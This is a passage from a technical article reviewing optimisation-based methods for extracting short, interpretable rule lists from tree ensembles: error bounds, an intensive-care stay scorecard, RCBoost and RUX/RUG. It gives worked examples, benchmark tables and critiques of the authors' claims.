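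However, the method can get stuck. For example, the list may contain a rule from one tree when a slightly better version exists in another. Adding the better rule first improves the predictions too little to justify a second penalty, and removing the old rule first makes them worse. The two rules would have to be swapped in one step, but the method changes one tree at a time. It also gives no lower bound to show how far a list is from the best one, and it sometimes finds no list of a particular size.

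On three data sets with ensembles of 100 trees, the approximate lists were slightly less accurate on new samples than the optimal ones. Liu and colleagues also tried solving a relaxation that allows fractional choices and then rounding the result, but the resulting lists were noticeably less accurate than those from the tree-by-tree method.

When the list of rules grows, for example from five rules to six, some of the original rules may disappear. The user can prevent this by requiring each list to include all the rules in the previous one. On four data sets, this requirement barely affected accuracy, partly because the lists were already largely nested.

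### The error bound

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the prediction error of the optimal list. They assume that each outcome is the sum of a true function of the variables, f*, and normally distributed noise with variance σ². Let E(f) be the average squared difference between a model f and the true function f* over the n training inputs. If f̂ is the optimal list under the per-rule budget, then with probability at least 1 − δ

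E(f̂) ≤ C × { min [E(f) + Σⱼwⱼ²/(nγ)] + σ²(KD log(enp) + log(1/δ))/n }.

The minimum is over all weighted lists of rules from the same ensemble that meet the budget. D is the maximum depth of the trees, p is the number of variables, e is about 2.718, and C is a constant that does not depend on the data. The first part is the error of the best possible list, including its ridge penalty. The second part is the error added by finding a good list from noisy data. For the per-condition and per-variable budgets, the term KD becomes K.

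The logarithm comes from counting the possible rules. A condition involves one of p variables, one of at most n thresholds and one of two directions, so there are at most 2np conditions. A rule with D conditions can therefore take at most (2np)^D forms, and a list of K rules at most (2np)^(KD), the logarithm of which is KD log(2np). When there are more possible lists, the best-fitting one can fit the noise more closely. Because the count includes every rule that any tree could contain, the bound holds for any kind of tree ensemble, even though the same data produced the trees and selected the rules.

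With K = 10, D = 5, n = 10,000 and p = 100, log(enp) is about 14.8. Before multiplying by σ² and C, the main term is 10 × 5 × 14.8/10,000 ≈ 0.074 for the per-rule budget and 0.015 for the per-condition budget. But the per-rule budget allows ten rules with up to 50 conditions in total, while the per-condition budget allows only ten conditions. Allowing the same ten long rules would require a per-condition budget of 50, which also gives a term of 0.074. The smaller term is an advantage only if a few conditions are enough to approximate the true function.

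The bound does not compare the list with the full ensemble. If no short list from the pool predicts well, the first part is large, so the bound allows a large error. The constant C multiplies this first part, so even with unlimited data the bound allows an error several times that of the best list. The bound covers only the training inputs, and it assumes that the user fixed K in advance rather than choosing it by testing.

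A similar error limit applies when the user stops the exact method early. If the gap between the objective value of the best list found and the lower bound is a fraction τ of that value, the error limit grows by a multiple of σ²τ. In the example above, a 1% gap would add 0.01, almost as much as the whole per-condition term. The approximate method has no such guarantee.

### Accuracy on 25 data sets

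Liu and colleagues used the approximate method for their main accuracy tests, so the error bound does not cover these results. They grew boosted ensembles with trees of depth 3, 5 and 7 on 25 regression data sets of about 400 to 41,000 samples. They then extracted lists of 10 to 25 rules and measured R² on new samples.

FIRE was the strongest of the other methods. The new method's R² was higher than FIRE's by about 50% at depth 7, 20% at depth 5 and 8% at depth 3. These gains are relative, so 50% could mean an R² of 0.60 instead of 0.40.

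Coverage probably explains most of this pattern. If a tree of depth 7 splits its samples evenly, each leaf covers 1/128 of them, so ten leaf rules cover at most 8%. FIRE can use only leaves, so none of its rules would cover the remaining samples. At depth 5, ten leaves cover at most 31%, and at depth 3 ten rules are enough to cover every sample. Real leaves vary in size, so these figures are only a rough guide. A FIRE user could probably avoid much of the problem by growing shallow trees, so the 8% gain with shallow trees is the most relevant one for anyone who can choose the depth.

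The gains over RuleFit also increased with depth. However, Liu and colleagues describe RuleFit as keeping rules at the ensemble's full depth. The original version also takes shorter rules from nodes higher up in the trees, so it might have done better on deep trees. ForestPrune did poorly with so few rules because it had to use them on whole trees.

Lists of ten rules lost a median of about 10% of the full ensemble's R², and lists of 25 rules lost about 5%. Removing almost all of the loss takes far more rules. In a separate test with ensembles of about 100,000 nodes, Liu and colleagues looked for the smallest model whose R² on held-out data was within 1% of the ensemble's. The median result was 190 times smaller than the ensemble but still had around 500 nodes. A model of that size saves memory and computing time, but it is too large for people to read.

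Two examples show how much of an ensemble's advantage over a single tree remains with ten rules. The first is the household-income survey, and the second is about how many days patients spend in intensive care. The table gives R² on new samples.

| | Ensemble | Ten rules | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Length of intensive-care stay | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

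On the income data, the ten rules keep about four fifths of the ensemble's advantage over the single tree, but the tree has only four leaves, so part of its disadvantage comes from being shorter. On the intensive care data, the rules keep nine tenths of the advantage, but even the ensemble explains only a third of the variation between patients. Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so neither comparison shows how faithful the rules are to the ensemble.

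### A scorecard for intensive-care stays

In the intensive-care example, Liu and colleagues chose the number of rules by cross-validation, which showed little improvement beyond ten rules. The rules mostly use measurements from the first 24 hours. Each rule that applies to a patient adds days to the predicted stay or subtracts them.

| If the patient … | Predicted stay |
|---|---|
| is on a mechanical ventilator, has at least 17 diagnoses, and does not receive pressure support (a mode that assists the patient's own breaths) | +3.05 days |
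| is on a ventilator, has at least 9 diagnoses, and has at least 10 measurements of tidal volume (the air moved in each breath) | +2.93 days |
| is on a ventilator, did not start in the cardiac surgery recovery unit, and received no non-invasive ventilation | +2.35 days |
| has a maximum plateau pressure (airway pressure on the ventilator) above 29.05 and a minimum bicarbonate level above 11.5 | +2.11 days |
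| has at least 22 diagnoses | +1.86 days |
| has a maximum plateau pressure of at most 23.35 | −1.82 days |
| is on a ventilator, breathes more than 20.85 times a minute on average, and has no metastatic cancer | +1.65 days |
| has cerebrovascular disease | +1.65 days |
| has widely varying tidal volumes | −0.97 days |
| has at most 7 diagnoses | −0.85 days |

The ten rules in the list have 19 conditions in total. Five rules have only one condition, and none has more than three. Liu and colleagues point out that doctors already use scorecards of this kind. APACHE II, a 1985 score for the severity of illness in intensive care, also adds up points for each abnormal measurement.

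The rules are easy to apply but harder to interpret one at a time, because they overlap. Four of them require mechanical ventilation, so no single line of the table gives the difference in stay between ventilated and non-ventilated patients. For example, a ventilated patient with 17 diagnoses can satisfy the first three rules at once, which adds 8.33 days. Interpreting a rule also requires describing its variable accurately. Liu and colleagues' commentary describes the cerebrovascular disease rule as being about cardiac conditions, but the variable records diseases of the blood vessels in the brain.

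Reading the rules as causes would be a more serious mistake. Patients with low plateau pressures have shorter predicted stays, which Liu and colleagues associate with less aggressive ventilator settings. But plateau pressure also depends on how stiff the lungs are, so patients with healthier lungs tend to have lower pressures and leave sooner. Lowering the pressure would not necessarily shorten a patient's stay by 1.82 days. Staff may also measure tidal volume more often because a patient is very ill, and taking fewer measurements would not make the patient recover faster.

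Liu and colleagues treat the number of diagnoses as known at admission. But if a hospital completes its diagnosis codes only at discharge, a long stay may itself add to the number, and the rule would be of little use for predicting on the first day how long a patient will stay.

A shorter stay is also not always a better outcome. One rule predicts a longer stay for patients with high plateau pressures, but excludes those whose bicarbonate fell very low, which is a sign of severely acidic blood. Liu and colleagues suggest that the patients the rule covers are ill enough to need long ventilation but not so acidotic that they deteriorate rapidly. Some of the excluded patients may therefore have had short stays because they died. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the pattern may be real and useful for prediction, but a doctor who assumed it was causal and acted on it could do harm.

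## Generating new rules from a linear program: RCBoost

The selection methods described so far can only choose among rules already in an ensemble. RCBoost (rule cover boosting), the second algorithm of Birbil and colleagues, starts from the leaves of a single tree and uses a linear program to decide which new rules to add. It is designed to make predictions more accurate rather than to shorten the list of rules.

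### The price of covering a sample

RCBoost uses the LP relaxation of MIRCO's covering model. It still minimizes the sum of (1 + wⱼ)zⱼ over all rules j, and the zⱼ of the rules that cover a sample must still add up to at least 1, but each zⱼ can now be a fraction.

Solving this program also gives a dual variable λᵢ for each constraint, and therefore for each training sample. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, every rule has a cost of 1 because all three defaulted, and the lowest total is 1.5. If Ana's constraint required 1.1 units of coverage instead of 1, the lowest total would be 1.55. Ana's dual variable is this rate of increase, 0.5 per unit of extra coverage. Ben's and Cleo's dual variables are also 0.5.

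Uchoa, Pessoa and Moreno (2024) explain in *Optimizing with Column Generation* that such rates can be interpreted as prices. Here λᵢ is the price of covering sample i. At the optimum, the prices add up to the total cost (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). If a rule has a positive zⱼ, the prices of its samples add up to its cost. A sample that the solution covers more than required has a price of zero, because tightening its constraint slightly would not increase the total cost.

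With these prices we can judge a rule that is not yet in the program. Its reduced cost is

(1 + wⱼ) − Σᵢ λᵢ, where the sum runs over the samples it covers.

A new pure rule covering all three borrowers would have a reduced cost of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Using one unit of it would replace coverage worth 1.5 at a cost of 1, so the total would fall. A new pure rule covering only Ana and Ben would have a reduced cost of 1 − 1 = 0 and would not lower the total.

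### Column generation

Each rule is a column of the coverage table, and column generation adds columns to a linear program only when their reduced cost is negative. *Column Generation* (Lübbecke, 2010) gives the classic example of a mill that cuts wide rolls of paper into narrower ones and must fill its orders from as few rolls as possible. Every way of cutting a roll is a variable, and there are usually too many to list. The solver starts with a few cutting patterns and solves this restricted master problem, which gives a dual value for each ordered width. It then solves the pricing subproblem by searching for the pattern whose pieces have the highest total dual value. If this pattern has a negative reduced cost, the solver adds it to the program and repeats the process. If not, the current solution is optimal over all patterns, including those never generated.

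The search can return any column with a negative reduced cost, not just the best one, and Lübbecke recommends trying fast approximate searches first. But only an exact search can prove that no useful column remains.

An exact search also shows how far the current solution could be from the optimum. If every rule has a cost of at least 1, the current total cost is V and the lowest reduced cost is −r, then no solution can have a total cost below V/(1 + r). For the three borrowers, V is 1.5 and r is 0.5, so the limit is 1, which is the cost of one pure rule that covers all three. An approximate search gives no such limit, because it doesn't find the lowest reduced cost.

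### The steps of RCBoost

RCBoost replaces the search for a new rule with an ordinary decision tree:

1. Give every training sample a weight of 1, grow a tree, and put all its leaves into the rule pool.
2. Solve the linear program for the current pool to get a price for every sample.
3. Add each sample's price to its weight.
4. Grow a new tree with these weights.
5. Calculate the reduced cost of each new leaf, using the prices from step 2. Add the leaves with a negative reduced cost to the pool and discard the others.
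6. If no leaf had a negative reduced cost, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The user can also limit the number of rounds. The weights affect the new tree through its impurity calculations, which use each class's share of the total weight instead of its share of the samples. For example, a leaf with eight defaulters and two repayers ordinarily has an impurity of 0.32. If one of the repayers has a price of 1.32, that borrower's weight rises to 2.32 and the leaf's impurity rises to 0.41. Separating the repayers from the defaulters then reduces impurity by a larger amount, so the tree algorithm is more likely to do it. Most decision-tree software accepts sample weights, so the method needs little more than that software and an LP solver.

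RCBoost classifies a new sample with MIRCO's class-count vote, in which each rule the sample satisfies adds the number of training samples it covers in each class. The leaves of the first tree stay in the pool, so every new sample satisfies at least one rule and RCBoost needs no fallback.

### Why the prices accumulate

Birbil and colleagues add up the prices from all rounds because many of them quickly fall to zero. In the first round, each sample is in exactly one leaf, so the program sets every zⱼ to 1, and the prices in each leaf must add up to the leaf's cost. The program doesn't determine how this amount is split among the leaf's samples. The simplex method, the traditional way to solve linear programs, puts the whole amount on one sample per leaf and sets the other prices to zero. With 1,000 samples and 20 leaves, 980 prices would be zero. In later rounds, simplex solutions still have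 no more positive prices than there are rules in the pool.

The weights start at 1 and only grow, so every sample still influences the next tree. If the latest dual prices were the only weights, that tree would ignore those 980 samples.

Accumulation may also even out some of the arbitrariness in the prices. Lübbecke notes that when many sets of prices are equally good, the simplex method returns an essentially random one. In the leaf with eight defaulters and two repayers, the price of 1.32 could just as well fall on a defaulter. The weighted impurity would then be 0.29, and separating the classes would reduce it by less than before.

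However, the prices change the weights slowly. In each round they add up to the program's total cost, which never exceeds the cost of the first tree. If that tree has 20 pure leaves, a round adds at most 20 to a total weight that starts at 1,000. Birbil and colleagues report that RCBoost used few rounds, so on larger data sets the later trees may differ from the first mainly because trees are sensitive to small changes. The prices matter more on small data sets, where a tree may have a leaf for every five or ten samples.

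The 1 in each rule's cost serves a second purpose here. Without it, a pure leaf would have zero cost and all its samples would have a price of zero, so a first tree with only pure leaves would provide no information for building the next tree.

Lübbecke describes a standard technique that resembles this accumulation. It searches for new columns using a mixture of current and earlier prices, but adds a column only if its reduced cost is negative at the current prices. When the search finds no such column, the technique continues, because an exact search that fails still improves the lower bound on the total cost. RCBoost instead stops at the first unsuccessful tree.

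### A weighted tree instead of an exact search

The true pricing subproblem would look for the rule with the lowest reduced cost among all possible rules. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) solves this problem as an integer program for a related two-class model. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) describes a similar procedure with a time limit, after which it stops without a proof of optimality. Lumadjeng and colleagues proved that the search is NP-hard in their later model.

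Birbil and colleagues describe the weighted tree as a proxy for this search. They argue that it tends to put high-priced samples of the same class into the same leaf. Such a leaf has a low impurity and a large sum of prices, both of which lower its reduced cost. But a tree algorithm measures only the mix of classes, not the sum of prices. A pure leaf with ten samples has the same impurity as one with 100, but the broader leaf has a lower reduced cost if the extra samples have positive prices.

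MIRCO's three-sample example shows the difference. Rule A covers the positive samples 1 and 2, and rule E covers the negative sample 3. If these two rules are the leaves of the first tree, the program's total is 2. A second tree that again separates the classes has the same two leaves, each with a reduced cost of zero, so RCBoost stops. Yet rule D, which covers all three samples, would lower the total to 1.44. So when RCBoost stops, we know only that the last tree had no useful leaf, and another tree might have had one.

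An exact search would probably make the predictions worse, though. The optimal cover often consists of one very broad rule, so an exact search could add to the pool a rule with no conditions, which covers every sample. With 700 repayers and 300 defaulters in the training data, that rule would add 700 votes for repayment and 300 for default to every prediction. A borrower in a pure leaf of 50 defaulters would then count as a repayer, by 700 votes to 350. A tree produces such a rule only if it makes no splits.

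Lumadjeng and colleagues give a different reason not to solve the pricing subproblem exactly: an optimal solution may overfit the training data. In the covering model, underfitting seems the greater danger, because the objective favours rules that are too broad.

### A cheaper cover with worse predictions

Rule D can still enter the pool if the three samples are part of a larger data set. Suppose A and E are leaves of the first tree, and the second tree reaches its depth limit with all three samples in one leaf, D. The prices of the three samples add up to 2, so D has a reduced cost of 1.44 − 2 = −0.56. RCBoost adds D to the pool, which lowers the total cost by 0.56.

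A lower covering cost does not necessarily mean better classification. Before D entered, rule E alone decided the prediction for sample 3, and the prediction was correct. Now E contributes one negative vote, while D contributes two positive votes and one negative vote, so the votes tie at two each and the prediction depends on how the software breaks ties.

This holds beyond the example. Any new leaf that merges two leaves of the first tree has a negative reduced cost in the first round, no matter how badly it mixes the classes, because one rule always adds less to the objective than two.

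Rules that correct earlier mistakes are harder to add. Suppose a first-tree leaf with eight defaulters and two repayers costs 1.32, and the second tree splits this group into two pure leaves that cost 1 each. The dual prices in the group add up to only 1.32, so at most one of the new leaves can have a negative reduced cost. Even if it is the leaf with the two repayers, the old leaf still votes. The two repayers then receive eight votes for default and four for repayment, so their prediction stays wrong until further rules change the balance.

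### The comparison with gradient boosting

Birbil and colleagues compare RCBoost with gradient boosting, which lowers a loss function step by step by moving in the direction in which it falls fastest. They combine the cost and the constraints of the linear program into one function, the Lagrangian:

L(z, λ) = Σⱼ (1 + wⱼ) zⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ (1 − Σⱼ zⱼ),

where the last sum runs over the rules that cover sample i. If zⱼ increases by one unit, L changes by 1 + wⱼ minus the prices of the samples that rule j covers, which is the rule's reduced cost. Adding rules with a negative reduced cost is thus a step downhill. Since a larger pool can never make the best total worse, the cost falls or stays the same in every round.

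The mathematics is correct. However, gradient boosting lowers a loss that measures the predictor's errors, whereas RCBoost lowers the cost of covering the training samples, which reflects errors only through the impurity of the rules. Birbil and colleagues treat this cost as the training loss of their classifier, but the classifier can make more training errors while the cost falls, as it may on sample 3.

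The methods also differ in how they use earlier rules. *Boosting Revisited* (2025) contrasts the usual boosting algorithms, which work stage by stage, with boosting by linear programming, which optimises the weights of all trees at once. RCBoost recalculates every zⱼ in each round, but its final vote ignores these values, so the optimisation affects predictions only by determining which rules enter the pool.

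### The comparison with margin maximisation

A sample's margin is the weighted vote for its correct class minus the vote for the wrong class, so a large positive margin means that the predictor is right by a wide majority. Many boosting algorithms give more weight to samples with small or negative margins. Birbil and colleagues argue that RCBoost does so too. They divide each rule's cost equally among the samples it covers, which gives each sample a share of

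μⱼ = (1 + wⱼ) / (number of samples that rule j covers).

The sum of μⱼzⱼ over all samples and the rules that cover them is the program's objective value, which equals the sum of the dual variables. Birbil and colleagues interpret the sum for a single sample as a combination of margins, where more impurity means a smaller margin. They conclude that samples with small margins receive large weights.

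The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two sums are equal but a sample's share and price can differ. Rule A gives samples 1 and 2 a share of 0.5 each, while the solver may set one price to 1 and the other to 0. The share also doesn't depend on whether the rule is right about a sample. In the leaf with eight defaulters and two repayers, all ten borrowers have a share of 0.132, although the leaf is right about eight and wrong about two.

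The number of samples a rule covers usually affects the share more than the rule's impurity does. Each sample gets a share of 0.5 in a pure leaf with two samples, but only 0.015 in an evenly mixed leaf with 100. In the first round, these shares are also the average dual values in the two leaves. The average weight therefore rises fastest in small leaves, even if they are pure and need no correction.

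Lowering the objective value can also reduce a margin. If the LP weights did decide the vote, replacing A and E with D would change sample 3's margin from 1 to −1. The argument works better for models with prediction errors or margins in their constraints, such as Lumadjeng and colleagues' linear program and LPBoost, an earlier method that Birbil and colleagues cite. In the former, every sample with a positive loss has the highest possible dual value of 1, so the dual values do emphasize samples that the current rules predict poorly.

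### Results on the same 15 data sets

Birbil and colleagues tested RCBoost with the same protocol as MIRCO and used cross-validation to choose the maximum number of rounds from 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200. They compared it with its starting tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm that gives more accurate trees a larger vote. The table shows average accuracy, beginning with the data set where RCBoost improved most on its starting tree.

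| Data set | Starting tree | RCBoost | Gradient boosting | AdaBoost | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| liver | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| diabetes | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| wine | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ILDP | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| tic-tac-toe | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| glass | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| seeds | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
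| WDBC | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| phoneme | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| ionosphere | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| mammography | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| oilspill | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| ecoli | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| transfusion | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| banknote | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.884 |

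RCBoost was more accurate than its starting tree on 13 data sets, equal to two decimal places on one and worse on one. On average it closed about three fifths of the accuracy gap between the starting tree and the forest, whereas MIRCO closed about an eighth of the corresponding gap. The forest was more accurate than RCBoost on ten data sets and less accurate on two.

Birbil and colleagues call RCBoost competitive with the two other boosting methods and note that it beat both on four data sets (liver, wine, seeds and transfusion). Its average is almost the same as gradient boosting's, but the four wins are small. On the wine data, it leads gradient boosting by one percentage point, or about two of the 178 samples.

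The boosting methods may also have performed below their best. The protocol allowed maximum tree depths of 5, 10 and 20, but boosting often works well with shallower trees. The listed settings do not include gradient boosting's learning rate, which controls how much each tree contributes.

The results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the linear program. Combining several different trees usually improves on a single tree, even if they differ only by chance. Running the same loop with random weights, or keeping every new leaf regardless of its reduced cost, would help isolate the effect of the prices, but Birbil and colleagues report neither test. The prices change the weights slowly, so a large part of the gain could come from having more trees.

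### The growing rule pool

RCBoost adds rules in every round and never removes any, so its predictor gets harder to read. A rule whose zⱼ falls to zero still votes. Birbil and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for numerical outcomes, where RCBoost may run for many rounds.

Birbil and colleagues suggest applying MIRCO or RuleFit to the final pool to get a short list. MIRCO can do this unmodified because it can select from any set of rules. However, it would minimise the same covering objective again, so from a pool with the rules A, E and D it would keep only D. A shorter list may also leave gaps between rules, because it no longer has to contain the complete first tree. They mention this risk but do not report the accuracy of the shortened lists.

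They also propose ways to keep the pool small from the start. RCBoost could add only the leaf with the most negative reduced cost in each round, or remove rules whose reduced cost has become high. It could also use the zⱼ from the last linear program as voting weights, so that rules with a weight of zero would drop out. In the three-sample example, that would again leave only D. Another proposal is to consider both impurity and reduced cost when choosing a split. The tree would then search more directly for rules that lower the covering cost, but this would improve the predictions only if that cost penalised errors more heavily.

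## Weighted rules with costs and fairness limits: RUX and RUG

RCBoost lowers a covering cost that depends little on errors, and its final vote doesn't use the weights in the linear program. In 2021, Birbil's group proposed a new linear program that changes both, and Lumadjeng and colleagues published the latest version in *Computers & Operations Research* in 2025. RUX (rule extraction) uses the program to select rules from a trained ensemble, while RUG (rule generation) uses it to grow its own rules by column generation.

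### Errors in the objective

Each rule j predicts one class and has a weight wⱼ. With two classes, let aᵢⱼ be 1 if rule j covers sample i and predicts its class correctly, −1 if it covers the sample and gets it wrong, and 0 if it doesn't cover the sample. The model is:

- minimise Σᵢ vᵢ + λ Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ
- subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼwⱼ + vᵢ ≥ 1 for every training sample i,
- with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and every vᵢ ≥ 0.

The sum in the constraint is the sample's margin, and vᵢ is the hinge loss, the amount by which the margin falls short of 1. A sample with a margin of 1 or more has no loss. If the wrong rules outweigh the right ones by 0.5, the margin is −0.5 and the loss is 1.5. The user sets the cost cⱼ of each rule and λ, which determines how much the costs matter relative to the errors.

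MIRCO's three-sample example now has a different solution. Rule A covers the positive samples 1 and 2, rule E covers the negative sample 3, and rule D covers all three and predicts positive. Suppose every rule has a cost of 1. Rule D with a weight of 1 leaves a loss of 2 on sample 3, for a total of 2 + λ. Rules A and E together leave no loss, for a total of 2λ. If λ is below 1, the solver chooses A and E. If λ is between 1 and 2, it chooses only A, because adding E would add λ to the total and remove a loss of only 1. The solver never chooses D, because A has the same cost and leaves a loss of only 1 on sample 3.

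Samples may therefore stay uncovered with a loss of 1 each, whereas MIRCO and RCBoost must cover every training sample. Lumadjeng and colleagues assign uncovered new samples to a default class. The linear program does not account for this default, so an uncovered sample has a loss of 1 even if the default class is correct.

### Three or more classes

Lumadjeng and colleagues handle several classes in one model by representing each class as a list of numbers. With K classes, the list for class k has a 1 in position k and −1/(K − 1) everywhere else. With three classes, the lists are (1, −½, −½), (−½, 1, −½) and (−½, −½, 1). Each rule that covers a sample contributes the list for its predicted class, multiplied by the rule's weight.

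In their worked example, a sample satisfies two rules for class 1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and one rule for class 3, with a weight of 0.3. The total is

1.1 × (1, −½, −½) + 0.3 × (−½, −½, 1) = (0.95, −0.70, −0.25).

The first number is the largest, so the prediction is class 1. The hinge loss is 1 minus the score of the true class, or zero if that score exceeds 1. Here the loss is 0.05 if the true class is 1, 1.70 if it is 2 and 1.25 if it is 3. In the linear program, a correct rule still has an aᵢⱼ of 1, but a wrong one has −1/(K − 1) instead of −1. The prediction is always the class whose rules have the largest total weight.

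This coding needs only one constraint per sample, regardless of the number of classes. But wrong rules matter less as the number of classes grows. With eleven classes, a wrong rule subtracts only a tenth of its weight. Suppose the rules for the true class have a total weight of 1.2 and the rules for one other class have a total weight of 1.5. The true class scores 1.2 − 0.15 = 1.05, so the loss is zero, but the other class wins the vote. A loss of zero guarantees a correct classification only with two classes, although Lumadjeng and colleagues state the guarantee without this restriction.

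### Prices for samples and new rules

RUX puts all the leaves of a trained ensemble into the rule pool and solves the linear program once. RUG starts with the leaves of one tree and uses the dual variables to find more rules. If βᵢ is the dual variable, or price, of sample i, the dual problem is:

- maximise Σᵢ βᵢ
- subject to Σᵢ aᵢⱼβᵢ ≤ λcⱼ for every rule j in the pool,
- with every βᵢ between 0 and 1.

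The upper limit of 1 on βᵢ comes from the loss variables. One unit of vᵢ adds 1 to the objective and contributes only to sample i's constraint, so the reduced cost of vᵢ is 1 − βᵢ. No reduced cost is negative at the optimum, so βᵢ cannot exceed 1. A variable with a positive value has a reduced cost of zero, so βᵢ is exactly 1 for any sample with a positive loss. This means that if we required slightly more margin on a sample that already falls short, its loss would rise by the same amount.

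RUG grows the next tree with these prices as sample weights. A sample whose margin is exactly 1 can have a positive price, so it can influence the new tree even if no earlier rule misclassified it, contrary to what Lumadjeng and colleagues write. In the three-sample example with λ = 0.5, rules A and E make no errors, yet the prices of samples 1 and 2 add up to 0.5 and the price of sample 3 is 0.5.

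The reduced cost of a new rule is λcⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢⱼβᵢ. Correctly classified samples lower it and misclassified samples raise it, so RUG can correct errors that RCBoost leaves in place. For example, when λ and all costs are 1, the leaf with eight defaulters and two repayers gets a weight of 1. Each repayer then has a loss of 2 and a dual value βᵢ of 1, and the defaulters' dual values add up to 3. If the next tree splits the group into two pure leaves, the reduced cost is 1 − 3 = −2 for the defaulters' leaf and 1 − 2 = −1 for the repayers' leaf, so both enter the pool. The next solution gives each new leaf a weight of 1 and the old leaf a weight of 0. In RCBoost, at most one of the new leaves could enter, and the old leaf kept its vote.

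The rest of the loop works as in RCBoost. In their main tests, Lumadjeng and colleagues ran at most 15 rounds with trees of depth 3 or 5, then dropped rules with a weight below 0.05.

### Rule length as a cost

If cⱼ is the number of conditions in rule j, a longer rule has to reduce the loss by more to be selected. Suppose a two-condition rule covers eight defaulters and two repayers, and a four-condition version covers only the eight defaulters. At a weight of 1, the short rule has a total of 4 + 2λ, because each repayer has a loss of 2. The long rule leaves the repayers uncovered, with a loss of 1 each, so its total is 2 + 4λ. The solver therefore selects the long rule if λ is below 1, the short rule if λ is between 1 and 3, and neither if λ is above 3.

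A rule's cost is multiplied by its weight, so the cost limits the number of rules only indirectly, as the lasso does. The cost also matters less in larger data sets, because the losses add up over all samples. With λ = 10, a two-condition rule is worth adding to an empty list if it is right about at least 21 more samples than it is wrong about. That margin is hard to reach with 200 samples but trivial with 400,000.

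Lumadjeng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model is globally interpretable if it has few enough rules overall that a person can read them all. It is locally interpretable if few rules apply to each sample, so a person can explain a single decision. A customer refused a loan needs only the rules that apply to their case, and may prefer specific reasons to the same three rules that everybody gets. A regulator approving the whole system needs to read every rule. RUG aims at local interpretability, and its rule lists are often too long for the regulator.

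RuleOpt, a free Python package, implements both RUX and RUG and works with ensembles from scikit-learn, LightGBM and XGBoost. Its *Rule Cost* page lists length, Gini impurity and two mixed measures as the available costs. The default is Gini impurity, so users who want short rules have to select another cost. RUG can also grow trees with tests that combine several variables, such as 0.73x₁ − x₂ < 0.15. RuleOpt's documentation recommends at most two variables per test, because combining variables makes tests harder to read.

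### Accuracy and rule counts

Lumadjeng and colleagues compared RUG with four other methods on 18 two-class data sets. Three of them build single trees: DT-h uses column generation, FSDT searches for sparse trees, and BinOCT solves an integer program. The fourth comes from *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2023), which extends the 2018 method of Dash, Günlük and Wei. Each method had a time limit of 300 seconds. The table shows averages. The F1 score is high only if a method finds most samples of the positive class and seldom predicts that class wrongly.

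| Method | Accuracy | F1 score | Rules | Conditions per rule | Rules per sample | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUG | 88.2% | 77.0% | 42 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4 |
| DT-h | 87.7% | 78.5% | 579 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 165 |
| FSDT | 86.6% | 74.1% | 19 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 163 |
| Lawless and colleagues | 85.6% | 68.7% | 3 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 283 |
| BinOCT | 64.7% | 35.3% | 8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 300 |

RUG's clearest advantage is speed. It took 41 seconds on the largest data set, which has 245,057 samples. It is slightly more accurate than the other methods, but it also uses more rules than all of them except DT-h. BinOCT's low scores are mostly due to the time limit. On several data sets, it never predicted the positive class correctly.

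One of the 18 data sets, on heart disease, looks faulty. Every method except BinOCT classified all the test samples correctly, whereas in Lumadjeng and colleagues' earlier version of the paper, no method reached 84% on data of the same name and size. The later data probably include a variable that reveals the diagnosis. The perfect scores raise every method's average except BinOCT's by about the same amount, so they don't change the ranking.

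With more than two classes, the limit on tree depth can substantially lower performance. On data about electric motor faults, with eleven classes, RUG scored 78% with 83 rules, while an ordinary tree scored 98% with 425 rules averaging almost 12 conditions each. In the earlier version, RUG could grow trees of depth 10 and scored 99% on the same data.

Only the earlier version reports results for RUX. It covers 23 data sets, with rule length as the cost:

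| Source of the rules | Accuracy of the ensemble | Accuracy with RUX | Conditions per rule | Rules per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87.7% | 86.8% | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| Gradient boosting | 88.8% | 83.7% | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| AdaBoost | 80.6% | 78.8% | 1.0 | 6.0 |

RUG had an accuracy of 88.5% in the same tests, with about four conditions per rule and six rules per sample.

Nearly all of gradient boosting's loss of accuracy comes from the five data sets with more than two classes, where average accuracy fell from 89% to 69%. On the motor data it fell from 99.6% to 34.2%. On the 18 two-class data sets, it fell by less than one percentage point. Two features of the method probably contribute to the larger drop with more than two classes. A leaf in gradient boosting holds a small correction to a score, which loses much of its meaning as a vote for one class. The coding of the classes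 also gives wrong votes only a small penalty when there are many classes.

With random forests, RUX was slightly more accurate than the ensemble on the two-class data sets (87.8% against 87.4%). On the tic-tac-toe data, it raised accuracy from 85% to almost 100%. This improves prediction, but it means the rules disagree with the forest on at least 14% of the samples, which is a problem if they are meant to explain it. Lumadjeng and colleagues describe RUX as a way to interpret a trained ensemble, but the linear program fits the observed outcomes rather than the ensemble's predictions, and they don't report fidelity.

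### The credit-risk case

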